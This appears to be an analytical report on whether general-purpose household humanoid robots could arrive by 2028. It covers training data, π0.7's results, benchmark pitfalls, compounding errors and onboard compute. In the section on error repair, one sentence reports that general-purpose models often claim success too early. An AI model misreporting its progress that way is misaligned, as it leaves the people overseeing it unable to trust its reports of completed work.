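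Goldberg writes that simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Some researchers avoid simulating contact at all. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a dissertation that Goldberg supervised, Fu (2026) describes a system that uses scans of objects and one video of a person doing a task to render many varied versions with a robot doing it. After ten minutes of human work, one graphics card produced demonstrations 27 times as fast as a teleoperator. This solves the labour problem for simple tasks, but because the system doesn't model contact forces, it can't teach a robot how to respond to them.

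Practice provides data that the other sources lack, because the robot encounters real friction and makes its own mistakes. A person can correct it during an attempt, or reinforcement learning can favour the movements that led to success. However, a robot has to be fairly good at a task before practising it produces much useful data.

### What π0.7 learned and how well it did

Physical Intelligence combined many of these sources to train π0.7. It used demonstrations from many kinds of robot in laboratories and real homes, public robot datasets, recordings of its earlier models controlling robots, human corrections, first-person video of people, and images and text from the web.

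A mixture like this can harm a robot policy, because a network that imitates both clumsy and skilled behaviour ends up somewhere in between. To avoid this, Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot works, the software sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. This makes failed attempts useful, because the network learns to distinguish them from good ones.

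The company tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions one after another, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill, and π0.7 followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. In another test, the robot had to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of what its demonstrations had shown. π0.7 could usually do this, while the older models struggled. These are good tests of how well a robot follows instructions, but weaker tests of whether it can run a household, because a person had already decided what needed doing.

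In the most impressive result, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had recorded no laundry folding on them. Most of its folding data came from small, light arms, and the UR5e arms are longer, much heavier and harder to control. π0.7 also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the small arms usually tilt the gripper. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for the ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with the UR5e either. On a scale that also gave credit for partly folded shirts, π0.7 scored 85.6% and the operators 90.9%.

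This comparison favors the robot more than it seems to. The operators had no practice, made only three attempts each, and would presumably have improved within an afternoon. Any of them could fold a shirt by hand almost every time. Each attempt also began with the shirt flat on the table, so neither the operators nor the robot had to untangle it. Still, the result is strong evidence that skills can transfer between robots, so developers may not need to start collecting data again for each new robot.

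Ai and colleagues report that the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data. It succeeded 60 to 80% of the time at new tasks, and at familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. The top of that range matches the 80% of tasks in the loose version of the 2028 forecast, but the company chose the tasks and many were short, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee maker. The robots were arms with two-fingered grippers, fixed in place or on mobile bases, and the model ran on a data-centre chip. The tests did not include a 30 kg humanoid that has to keep its balance while it works.

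### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's larger claim is that π0.7 shows early signs of compositional generalisation, the ability to solve a new problem by recombining skills learned separately. The company's paper *π0.7* (2026) compares this to a language model that can translate into French and write in the data format JSON, and can therefore put a French translation into JSON without having seen that combination. This is harder for a robot. A robot that can open a drawer, pick up a vegetable and put it in a container can make most of the movements needed to load an air fryer, but it still has to recognise that the fryer's basket opens like a drawer and do everything in the right order.

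The company had collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer. When someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* counts this as a failure. The robot did much better when a person then coached it one step at a time, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

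After several of these sessions, the company used the coach's instructions to train a higher-level network to instruct the robot in the coach's place. The robot could then load the fryer without a coach. Across five new tasks, Ai and colleagues found that the robot did about as well with the network's instructions as with live coaching. Nobody had teleoperated the robot through any of these tasks.

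Coaching therefore supplied the order and timing of the steps, while π0.7 could already perform the movements. This is encouraging for optimists, because general-purpose models plan well and one might be able to replace the coach. But the coach also watched the robot, so a replacement model would have to detect when a step had failed and choose the next instruction.

It is harder to establish how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket in a home, including one of it pushing the basket in, and some related data from DROID, a public dataset. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* instead mentions two relevant recordings in all, including one from a public dataset that shows a robot putting a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. Putting a bottle inside would be much closer to the test than pushing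 a basket shut.

Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data, and suggest that remixing old skills may be what compositional generalisation is. That seems fair. A few recordings of different robots are unlikely to have taught this robot the whole routine, so it probably did recombine skills. But an air fryer opens much like a drawer, so the example provides little evidence about jobs that need a movement the robot has never made. It also provides little evidence about longer work, since the hardest of these new tasks took no more than about five minutes.

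### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 gives the best-known estimate of how many recordings a robot needs in total. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At one year of data per year, collecting that much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

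Goldberg takes the larger number from a post by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, and a rough calculation supports it. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. That is about the amount of text used to train the largest language models of the time.

The extrapolation is much weaker, because it assumes that nobody will collect data any faster. If the largest dataset doubled every year from August 2025, it would reach 100,000 years of data in early 2042. If it grew tenfold every year, it would reach that size in August 2030. It would have to grow about 32-fold every year to do so by the end of 2028.

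Current plans fall well short of this. If ACE Robotics reached 50 million hours, which is within the range its chairman hopes for, it would have about 5,700 years of data, or 6% of the gap. A fleet of 100,000 humanoids (fewer than China expected to make in 2026) could collect about 33,000 years of data annually if each recorded eight hours a day, but few humanoids do varied work in homes.

Goldberg's calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much robot data as a chatbot needs text. But a VLA starts with a network that has already learned from much of that text and from images, so π0.7 needed robot recordings mainly to learn movements. No one knows how much robot data would be enough, but it could be far less than 100,000 years' worth.

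Counting in years may be misleading as well. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by Scientific American, has calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models train on. Measured in years, however, the language model has far more experience, about 100,000 years to the child's four. Neither unit shows how much of the data a learner can use. In a video of a table, for example, most of each frame repeats the one before. Children learn to handle objects in a few years, helped by brains and hands that evolved for the job. Goldberg's number therefore can't be a minimum for every possible learner, although it might be about right for present methods.

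Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually but disputes the predicted dates. He wants companies to start with narrow jobs, use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, and collect data while the robots work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. At that rate of 5.5 years of data per year, closing the gap would still take about 18,000 years, and all of the data concerns parcels. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to focus on more data or on this kind of engineering. The choice makes little difference for a 2028 deadline, because Goldberg's approach would produce general-purpose robots only after robots had mastered many narrow jobs in turn.

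### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks more of the same data would not help, because it is the wrong kind. He argues that in the three great successes of learning from raw data (speech recognition, image labelling and language models), engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks copy part of the structure of the visual cortex, and language models break text into common pieces of words. People already knew how to record sounds, pictures and words and play them back to someone else, but they have no comparable technology for touch, so developers don't know what a robot should learn from.

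Brooks then shows how much human hands depend on touch. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Brooks also thinks that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while a typical robot policy maps sensor readings directly to actions. He concludes that training robots by having them watch people, as Figure and Tesla intend to do, will not make them dexterous.

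The match demonstration can also support the other side, since the woman did light the match, and many people would still welcome a kitchen robot that took four times as long as a person. But she had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, so a robot without any sense of touch would probably do worse.

π0.7 provides better evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's claim. Its inputs are camera images, joint positions and instructions, with no touch sensors, yet it makes espresso, peels vegetables and assembles boxes. Cameras on the wrists can make up for some of what it can't feel. Brooks could answer that these tasks were chosen to suit the hardware, and that folding cloth in particular needs neither fine touch nor much precision. Robot makers don't all disagree with him either, as Wang Xingxing's complaint about the "last millimetre" shows.

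Researchers are also trying to give robots a sense of touch. Fu describes an industrial robot that uses images from a tactile sensor to work out how it is holding a part, lines the part up, and inserts it with the help of a camera. The robot collects its own training data by starting with the part already in place and gripping it in different ways. This shows that a robot can learn from touch, but only for a single job with a known answer. Handling buttons, wet glasses and tangled cables would require sensors that survive daily use and data from many kinds of contact.

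Brooks's argument is much stronger against the strict version of the 2028 forecast than against the loose one. If fewer than one ordinary chore in five needs fine touch, a robot could meet the loose version's standard without it. Brooks has predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use will stay ["pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036"]. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but his prediction includes a date, so it can be checked.

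### Whether the recipe for language works for robots

LeCun's doubts go beyond touch. At Davos in January 2026, he said that no company building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He argues that the approaches that succeeded with language don't work for robotics. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose robots move bins, rejects the idea that more training data is the answer. He expects robots to need ten years before they do useful work in homes.

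There are good reasons to expect robots to have more trouble learning from data than language models did. People had already written the text that language models learn from, and text is also what those models have to produce, but nobody had recorded the motor commands for washing up. A hand can also move in endless slightly different ways, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed list of word pieces. And a bad movement is more likely to break something than a poor sentence is.

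The results from π0.7 are strong evidence that at least some methods from work on language and images carry over to robots. The model uses three of them, a pretrained network, a detailed prompt and a broad mixture of data, and each appears to help. Its success rate of 60 to 80% on new tasks contradicts *Media Monitor*'s report that VLAs are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data, at least for tasks fairly close to old ones. LeCun and Hurst could still be right that the approach will stall before it produces a robot anyone would leave alone in a kitchen.

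Scaling laws persuaded language model developers to keep scaling up, and robotics has some similar results. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models trained with the quality labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the added recordings were worse, while more data could make models trained without the labels worse. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Fu also found that extra pretraining data improved a robot's block stacking.

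These experiments show that more data can help and that variety matters a great deal, but they don't establish a scaling law for general skill. The laundry experiment tested four dataset sizes on one task, for which the robot already had demonstrations. To predict when a robot will cope with an unfamiliar home, researchers would need to measure how performance in unfamiliar homes changes as data increases.

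### Results that would settle the argument

A developer could measure that curve by training the same VLA on one, three, ten and thirty times as much robot data. Outsiders would then choose new tasks in new homes, check that nothing similar was in the training data, and allow no coaching. The shape of the curve would matter more than any single score. Suppose a robot fails 30% of new tasks and each tenfold increase in data halves its failures. Ten times the data would cut failures to 15%, enough to meet the 80% success threshold. Cutting them to 1% would take about 80,000 times the data, and Goldberg's gap would look realistic again. If failures stopped falling while still above 20%, that would strongly support LeCun and Hurst.

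Touch needs a separate test, because a flat curve could mean either that the learning method is poor or that the robot's body can't do the task. The simplest test is to have skilled operators control the same robot through the same tasks after plenty of practice, using its cameras but no touch feedback. If they succeed where the VLA fails, the robot has enough information and the problem is the learning. If they fail too, adding touch sensors for both the operators and the VLA would show whether Brooks is right. The shirt-folding study was a small version of this test, but each person made only three attempts, too few to show how well a practised operator can fold a shirt with the UR5e.

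## From benchmark scores to dependable work

To meet the forecast's third condition, a robot has to work dependably outside the laboratory, with nobody standing by to intervene. The scores quoted for robots mostly come from benchmarks, many of which run only in simulation. *Technical Performance*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, contrasts 89.4% success on RLBench, the simulated arm tasks that METR examined, with 12% on "real household tasks". The 12% appears to come from BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which ranks systems on simulated household activities. The best team there had completed 12.4% of the held-out tasks in November 2025. If so, neither number measures how a robot would perform in a real kitchen.

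### Scenes that resemble the training data

If a mug always stands to the left of the plate in training, a robot policy can learn to reach left without learning to find the mug. NVIDIA, which makes chips and models for robots, warns that training and test scenes almost always come from the same visual source. A policy may then score highly only because it has memorised those scenes.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Grid Robotics' survey of general-purpose models in robotics, reports that VLAs that had scored more than 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, dropped to about 50% on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the scenes and instructions. Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, a system in which Astra combined motion tools with the VLA π0.5 scored 94.0% on the altered tasks, compared with 53.0% for π0.5 alone in a different test set-up. Systems can therefore overcome poor scores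 on an altered benchmark, but doing so is weak evidence of generality, since Astra scored only 19.0% on RobotWorld, a broader set of 84 tasks.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) tested robot policies in simulated copies of scenes from several robot datasets and found that results depended heavily on the dataset. One policy, X-VLA, was among the two best in scenes from one dataset but scored 0% in scenes from another, where the best policy scored 19.05%. Changing the backgrounds also hurt performance.

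Physical robots can be just as sensitive. *The VLA Reality Check* describes a test in which the makers of PhAIL, a leaderboard for robot policies, covered a real robot arm's external camera. The performance of NVIDIA's GR00T fell by 22 percentage points, while that of Physical Intelligence's OpenPI fell by only six. In a home, an open cupboard door could block a camera in the same way.

### A simulated world that waits

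A large model can take tens of seconds to choose a robot's next action, and many simulators pause until it has. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets a model look at the scene without simulated time passing. In a real kitchen, a pan keeps heating while the robot waits for its next instruction.

The effect can be large. Grid Robotics describes a simulated test called RT-Safe that ran eight models on the same difficult routes, both with pauses and live. Collisions were 12.3 times as frequent in the live version, and the share of runs that succeeded safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. But the models completed about as many routes live as they did with pauses, so a score based only on completion would not have shown the problem.

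Other tests show a smaller drop in performance. In the Embodied First Exam, Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with changing scenes when the simulation paused and 17 when it kept running, about a quarter fewer. The drop should be smaller for folding laundry than in either test, because a shirt on a table stays where it is.

### Resets and simplified contact

After a failed attempt in the laboratory, a person or a program usually puts the objects back and the robot starts again. In a home, the robot would have to continue from the failure, for example with a broken egg on the floor. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery by starting simulated robots in the middle of a failure, such as a missed grasp or a knocked-over object. The best of 18 systems scored 44.2 out of 100.

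Models' scores on ordinary tasks were a poor guide to their scores on recovery. Of two VLAs, Xiaomi's scored 18.1 on ordinary tasks and 5.8 on recovery, while InternVLA-A1.5 scored 11.3 on ordinary tasks and 23.2 on recovery. The recovery tests used different tasks from the ordinary ones, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of resets.

Simulators also simplify what happens when objects touch. Grid Robotics notes that simulators may model soft objects, fluids, wear and loose gears badly, and that a real robot's motor strength and battery voltage change over time. Some benchmarks leave out difficult contact on purpose. In the Rubik's cube tasks that Chen and colleagues designed, fixtures support the cube, help the robot grasp it and control its layers, so solving the cube is little evidence that a robot could hold and twist a real one.

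Simulated scores can also be too low. A small language model, which controls robots by writing code, stacked cubes in 44% of simulated attempts but 76% of attempts on a real arm, with no extra training. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* explains that the model worked through programming commands rather than camera images, so differences in appearance between simulation and reality barely mattered.

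Simulators can be useful for comparing policies even when they predict the wrong success rates. NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as *RoboArena* (2025), which tests them on real robots. None of these results isolates the effect of contact physics, because cameras, lighting and delays also differ between a simulator and a laboratory.

### Lenient scoring and selected videos

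Scores also depend on what counts as success. The leading team on BEHAVIOR completed 12.4% of tasks but scored 26.0% on a measure that gives partial credit. Partial credit helps researchers compare weak systems, but most owners would want a robot to finish the task.

Time limits can matter even more. Grid Robotics cites a recount of one system's results on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot arm tasks. The system had appeared to succeed 47.1% of the time, but all but two of its successes came after the benchmark's step limit. Counting only those two, its success rate was 1.0%.

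Some tests also signal to the system when it has succeeded, whereas a robot alone in a house has to judge for itself when to stop. When researchers removed that signal for two systems on ten RoboDojo tasks, one system's score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and the other's from 42.0 to 26.1.

Companies can also choose which attempts to show. Physical Intelligence released videos of robots doing a set of difficult chores, known as the Robot Olympics, that included washing a frying pan and opening a thin plastic bag. The company said the robots worked autonomously in all the videos, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reported that they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. At that rate, a robot has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so a company can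 easily get a video of a success.

An impressive result can also depend on help that viewers may not notice. In April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. It ran on a premapped course and had a crew of handlers, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

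### The same tests in simulation and on a real robot

RobotAgentBench includes a direct comparison of simulated and physical performance. Mao and colleagues, from the company Aether AI and two University of California campuses, copied a room from a real home into a simulator and created 50 layouts from it. They then tested three systems on corresponding tasks in the simulator and on a physical AgiBot G1. This robot has two arms and a mobile base, so it doesn't have to balance on legs.

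InternVLA-A1.5 is a VLA, and OpenWAM-Alpha is a world-action model, a robot policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The third system was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, which wrote programs to control the robot. In each setting, the researchers provided 50 training demonstrations for each basic action and short task, and 10 for each long task and open-ended scenario, then tested each system 30 times per task or scenario.

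| Score out of 100, simulation → physical robot | InternVLA-A1.5 | OpenWAM-Alpha | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out stated tasks | 11.8 → 10.7 | 14.5 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 33.0 |
| Finding what needs doing | 1.2 → 1.7 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 38.4 → 33.3 |
| Choosing the right object from context | 12.5 → 10.0 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 45.8 → 44.2 |
| Recovering from failures | 20.8 → 15.0 | 5.5 → 5.3 | 24.1 → 25.0 |
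| Coping with disturbances | 42.7 → 30.0 | 9.2 → 10.5 | 26.8 → 24.0 |
| Average of the five | 17.8 → 13.5 | 8.5 → 8.2 | 34.2 → 31.9 |
| Open-ended scenarios | 1.4 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 6.0 |

Codex's average score fell by only 2.3 points when it moved to the physical robot. It fell much further when the tests changed from separate skills to open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner or hosting guests. Even in simulation, it dropped from 34.2 to 8.7. The coding agents often chose sensible tasks, but they made frequent errors in carrying them out and then got stuck retrying a single task.

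The small gap between simulation and reality is limited evidence. Mao and colleagues adjusted the simulator until replayed demonstrations had the same results as in the real home, which few developers could do for every customer's house. Scores near zero in simulation also can't fall much further in reality. With 30 pass-or-fail trials of a task, the success rate has a standard error of up to about nine percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

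Better designs may improve these results. In simulation, a version of Codex that could choose between its own code and InternVLA's movements scored 15.4 on open-ended scenarios, but it was not among the three systems in the physical comparison. Letting Codex refine its control programs over ten rounds of practice raised its simulated score from 8.4 to 10.8. Both changes helped, but the scores remain very low. They measure progress through a scenario, so a score of 15.4 does not mean the robot finished 15% of the dinners.

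### Rankings and newer tests

In *RoboArena*, evaluators at several sites choose their own scenes and tasks, run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which, and say which did better. This makes it hard for a developer to train for the test. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI led with 1,924 points, ahead of an NVIDIA model with 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, the leader would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. The ranking measures only relative performance, so both could still fail at most tasks.

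Combining benchmarks is also difficult because a model can rank high on one and low on another. By early November 2026, Playground Research's Robot Intelligence Index drew on 22 simulated and physical benchmarks. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and sets the probability that model i beats model j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). The index gives more weight to benchmarks with independent evaluators and repeatable scores. Grid Robotics reports that of the 23 models in the top three on some benchmark, 13 were in the bottom half on another. A company can therefore honestly advertise a top-three result for a model that does worse than most of its competitors on a different test.

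The research firm Artificial Analysis has also started testing robots, and it previewed a test of physical robot arms in October 2026. Coding agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person completes in 20 seconds, and they spent most of that time working out what to do, according to Grid Robotics.

In November Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, the kind of lightweight robot the forecast describes. Each model gets five practice episodes for each of ten household and industrial tasks. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. These changes make memorising scenes less useful, but the simulation still can't show whether a real G1 would drop objects.

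### How errors add up over a long job

Even a robot that rarely makes mistakes is likely to make one if the job is long enough. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the probability of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. Emptying a dishwasher of 50 items takes about 100 steps, counting one grasp and one placement for each item. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%, and at 99.99%, to about 99%.

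The calculation assumes that one error ruins the job, but people make small mistakes constantly and put them right. Suppose a robot notices and repairs a share r of its errors. Its chance of finishing the job becomes:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With p still at 99%, repairing half of all errors raises the chance of emptying the dishwasher from 37% to about 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to about 90%, as would making one tenth as many errors. Better error repair could therefore make robots dependable much sooner than better grasping alone.

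A high repair rate is hard to achieve because a robot has to notice the error, still be able to undo it, and then repair it correctly. If it manages each of these 90% of the time, it repairs only 73% of its errors and empties the dishwasher about 76% of the time.

Current systems seem to be far below that. In the open-ended scenarios that Mao and colleagues simulated, the best repair rate was 38.9%, for Codex after its ten rounds of practice. At that rate, the robot would have about a 54% chance with the dishwasher even if each step had a 99% chance of success, which is much better than these systems achieve. A robot also can't repair errors it hasn't noticed, and according to Grid Robotics, general-purpose models often report success too early.

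Real errors are not independent either. A robot that can't grip wet glass will probably fail with every wet glass in the rack. For the same average success rate, a perfect run is therefore more likely than pⁿ, because the errors cluster in certain jobs. But clustering also makes retries less useful, since the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first. The robot has to try a different grip or ask for help instead.

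Some errors can't be undone, and a humanoid can't always stop safely while it computes a response. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the Robot Olympics points out that a humanoid falls if it loses power, and he prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head. The results on his challenge made him more optimistic, and he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. Even the new estimate is later than both of the forecast's deadlines.

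### Robots at work

Production of humanoids has grown quickly, but the totals are hard to reconcile. At its first-half pace, China alone would make more than 80,000 in 2026, while JPMorgan forecast worldwide shipments of 60,000. Unsold stock or different definitions of a humanoid might explain the difference.

Neither total measures how many robots do useful work. If China made 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and the same share went to performances, teaching, data collection and tours as IDC found for 2025, fewer than 15,000 would be left for everything else.

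The best results from factories and warehouses come from the companies themselves. The American company Figure says its F.03 humanoid sorted 12,732 packages in a 10-hour contest against an intern, who sorted 12,924, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. The robot took 2.83 seconds per package and the intern 2.79. This is impressive speed for a single repeated job, but a package count doesn't show how many the robot mishandled. Figure claimed 95% accuracy in a separate one-hour demonstration that Rivière and Denain examined. At that rate, the robot would have mishandled about 640 of the 12,732 packages.

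CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. AgiBot claimed 99.99% for its factory livestream, though only after a month of rehearsals. These claims make it plausible that a humanoid can become dependable at work its developers have prepared it for.

Rivière and Denain found the clearest commercial success in warehouses, with robots that are neither humanoid nor light. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. This estimate is less certain than one based on published work logs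 would be.

PhAIL tested general robot policies on similar work. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, a robot arm moves items from one container to another while an operator supervises it without knowing which policy is running. The main measures are items moved per hour and the average time before the robot fails or needs help. *The VLA Reality Check* reports that in April 2026 the best of four open-source VLAs reached 5% of human throughput, and the average time between human assists was about four minutes.

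A robot that needs an assist every four minutes would need about 120 in an eight-hour shift. If each assist takes a minute, one attendant could keep at most five robots going, which together would do about a quarter of one person's work. The results come from open-source models, so the best private ones may be much better. But purpose-built warehouse robots already do this kind of picking well, which suggests that the VLAs lose a lot of performance by being general.

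There is less evidence about homes. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain thought folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use, because Physical Intelligence's models had done both in unfamiliar homes. Robots were unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning, and none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta. Their assessment predates π0.7 and GPT-6 Astra, so it may now be too pessimistic.

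Speed is a smaller problem in homes than in factories. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, so a half-hour chore would take between an hour and a half and five hours. That is fine if the owner is at work. How much help the robots need from people matters more. NEO's owners can call on 1X's remote experts, so the number of robots delivered doesn't measure how much housework the robots do by themselves. An outsider would also need to know how many hours they worked, how often a person stepped in, and what share of the time someone controlled them remotely.

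Researchers don't yet have a good substitute for such records. Grid Robotics found no benchmark that tests whether a robot can keep up a role for several days, and none that measures how well real robots carry out real users' wishes from one session to the next.

### Useful without general intelligence

Optimists can reply that robots have often become useful without general intelligence. Factory arms weld the same joint thousands of times, delivery robots carry food in several cities, and robots that clean floors and mow lawns are already a $10 billion market, according to Rivière and Denain. Stanford HAI also reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment. So a robot can score low on a broad benchmark and still have commercial value, and many light humanoids could be earning money by 2028 even if none can cook dinner.

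This reply is much weaker support for the forecast itself. Developers made these machines dependable by narrowing what they had to do. A factory can arrange everything around a welding arm, and a robotaxi has one kind of job and can often pull over when something goes wrong. The forecast requires one machine to be dependable across a wide range of tasks, in places that nobody has arranged for it. If 10,000 humanoids were sorting parcels reliably in 2028, their makers would have a good business, but they would still have to demonstrate that the robots could also clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

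## Whether the model can run on the robot itself

Under the strict version of the forecast, the model must run on the robot itself. A robot that cleaned an unfamiliar kitchen perfectly would still fail if the model directing it ran in a data centre. The loose version allows remote servers, so the robot needs an onboard computer only for movements that can't wait for a server's reply.

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor is one of the most powerful computers sold for this purpose. *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (CNX Software, 2025) reports that its largest module, the T5000, measures 100 by 87 mm, has 128 GB of memory, can read 273 GB from that memory each second, and draws 40 to 130 watts. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives the same memory and maximum power. According to NVIDIA, 1X is building on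 Thor, and 1X's NEO robot weighs about 30 kg, so Thor is a realistic computer for a lightweight robot.

### Memory and memory bandwidth

While a model is working, all its weights (also called parameters) normally have to be in the computer's memory:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can save memory by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation, but the model usually loses some accuracy.

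OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a better example. It has 1.05 trillion parameters according to its technical documentation, as reported in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 525 GB, about four times Thor's memory. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors to run the model.

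A smaller model would fit. Mistral Small 4, listed in NVIDIA's catalogue as *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, has 119 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 60 GB of memory, which leaves room for the operating system, the camera images and the text the model is working on.

Fitting in memory doesn't make a model fast enough. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read every weight the model uses. That sets a limit on speed:

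highest output speed for one stream ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into specialised parts. It uses four of its 128 parts for each token, plus one that is always active. Exame gives the active total as 49 billion parameters, or 24.5 GB at 4 bits, so Thor could produce at most about 11 tokens a second, even if the model fitted in Thor's memory. The news.at article gives 52 billion, which lowers the limit to 10.5. If Large 4 used all its weights for every token, Thor could produce only one token every two seconds.

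Eleven tokens a second is faster than people talk, but reasoning models often write out a lot of reasoning before they act. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take three minutes. Small 4 uses about 6 billion parameters per token, so it could write 2,000 tokens in about 22 seconds.

A faster processor would hardly help, because Thor's would already spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so Thor's advertised peak of 2,070 trillion operations a second would in theory be enough to generate about 21,000 tokens a second with Large 4. A data centre avoids much of the waiting by reading the weights once for many customers' requests, but a robot usually has only its own request to work on. Developers can have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which raises the limit on speed somewhat.

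### Power and heat

Unitree's specifications for the 35 kg G1 list a lithium battery with 13 cells in series and a capacity of 9 amp-hours, or roughly 420 watt-hours. Unitree says the robot runs for about two hours, so it uses about 210 watts on average. Adding a Thor at full power would raise that to 340 watts and cut the running time to about an hour and a quarter. With the Thor at its minimum of 40 watts, the battery would last about an hour and 40 minutes. The actual loss of running time would be a bit smaller, because the Thor would take over work from a computer the G1 already carries.

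Almost all of that power turns into heat. At 130 watts, a Thor gives off more heat than an adult sitting still, and it shares a small torso with warm motors. Fans and heat sinks add weight and noise, and a chip that gets too hot has to slow down. A robot can probably manage 130 watts, but it couldn't carry the sort of server that runs Large 4. Eight processors drawing 700 watts each, as NVIDIA's H100 can, would empty the G1's battery in less than five minutes.

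### Response time

Some decisions also have to be made quickly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested language models on several robot bodies, including a simulated G1. They estimate that a model would need to issue about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints directly. Models that answered without reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. To measure the models' ability separately from their speed, the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided.

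Running the model on the robot would not make it fast enough. The G1 in the study has 29 joints. Even at one token per joint, Large 4 on a Thor would need about 2.6 seconds for each command, no faster than the models in the study. Reaching 83 commands a second would require about 2,400 tokens a second. Thor's memory bandwidth allows that speed only for models with up to about 230 million active parameters at 4 bits each, and Large 4 has more than 200 times as many.

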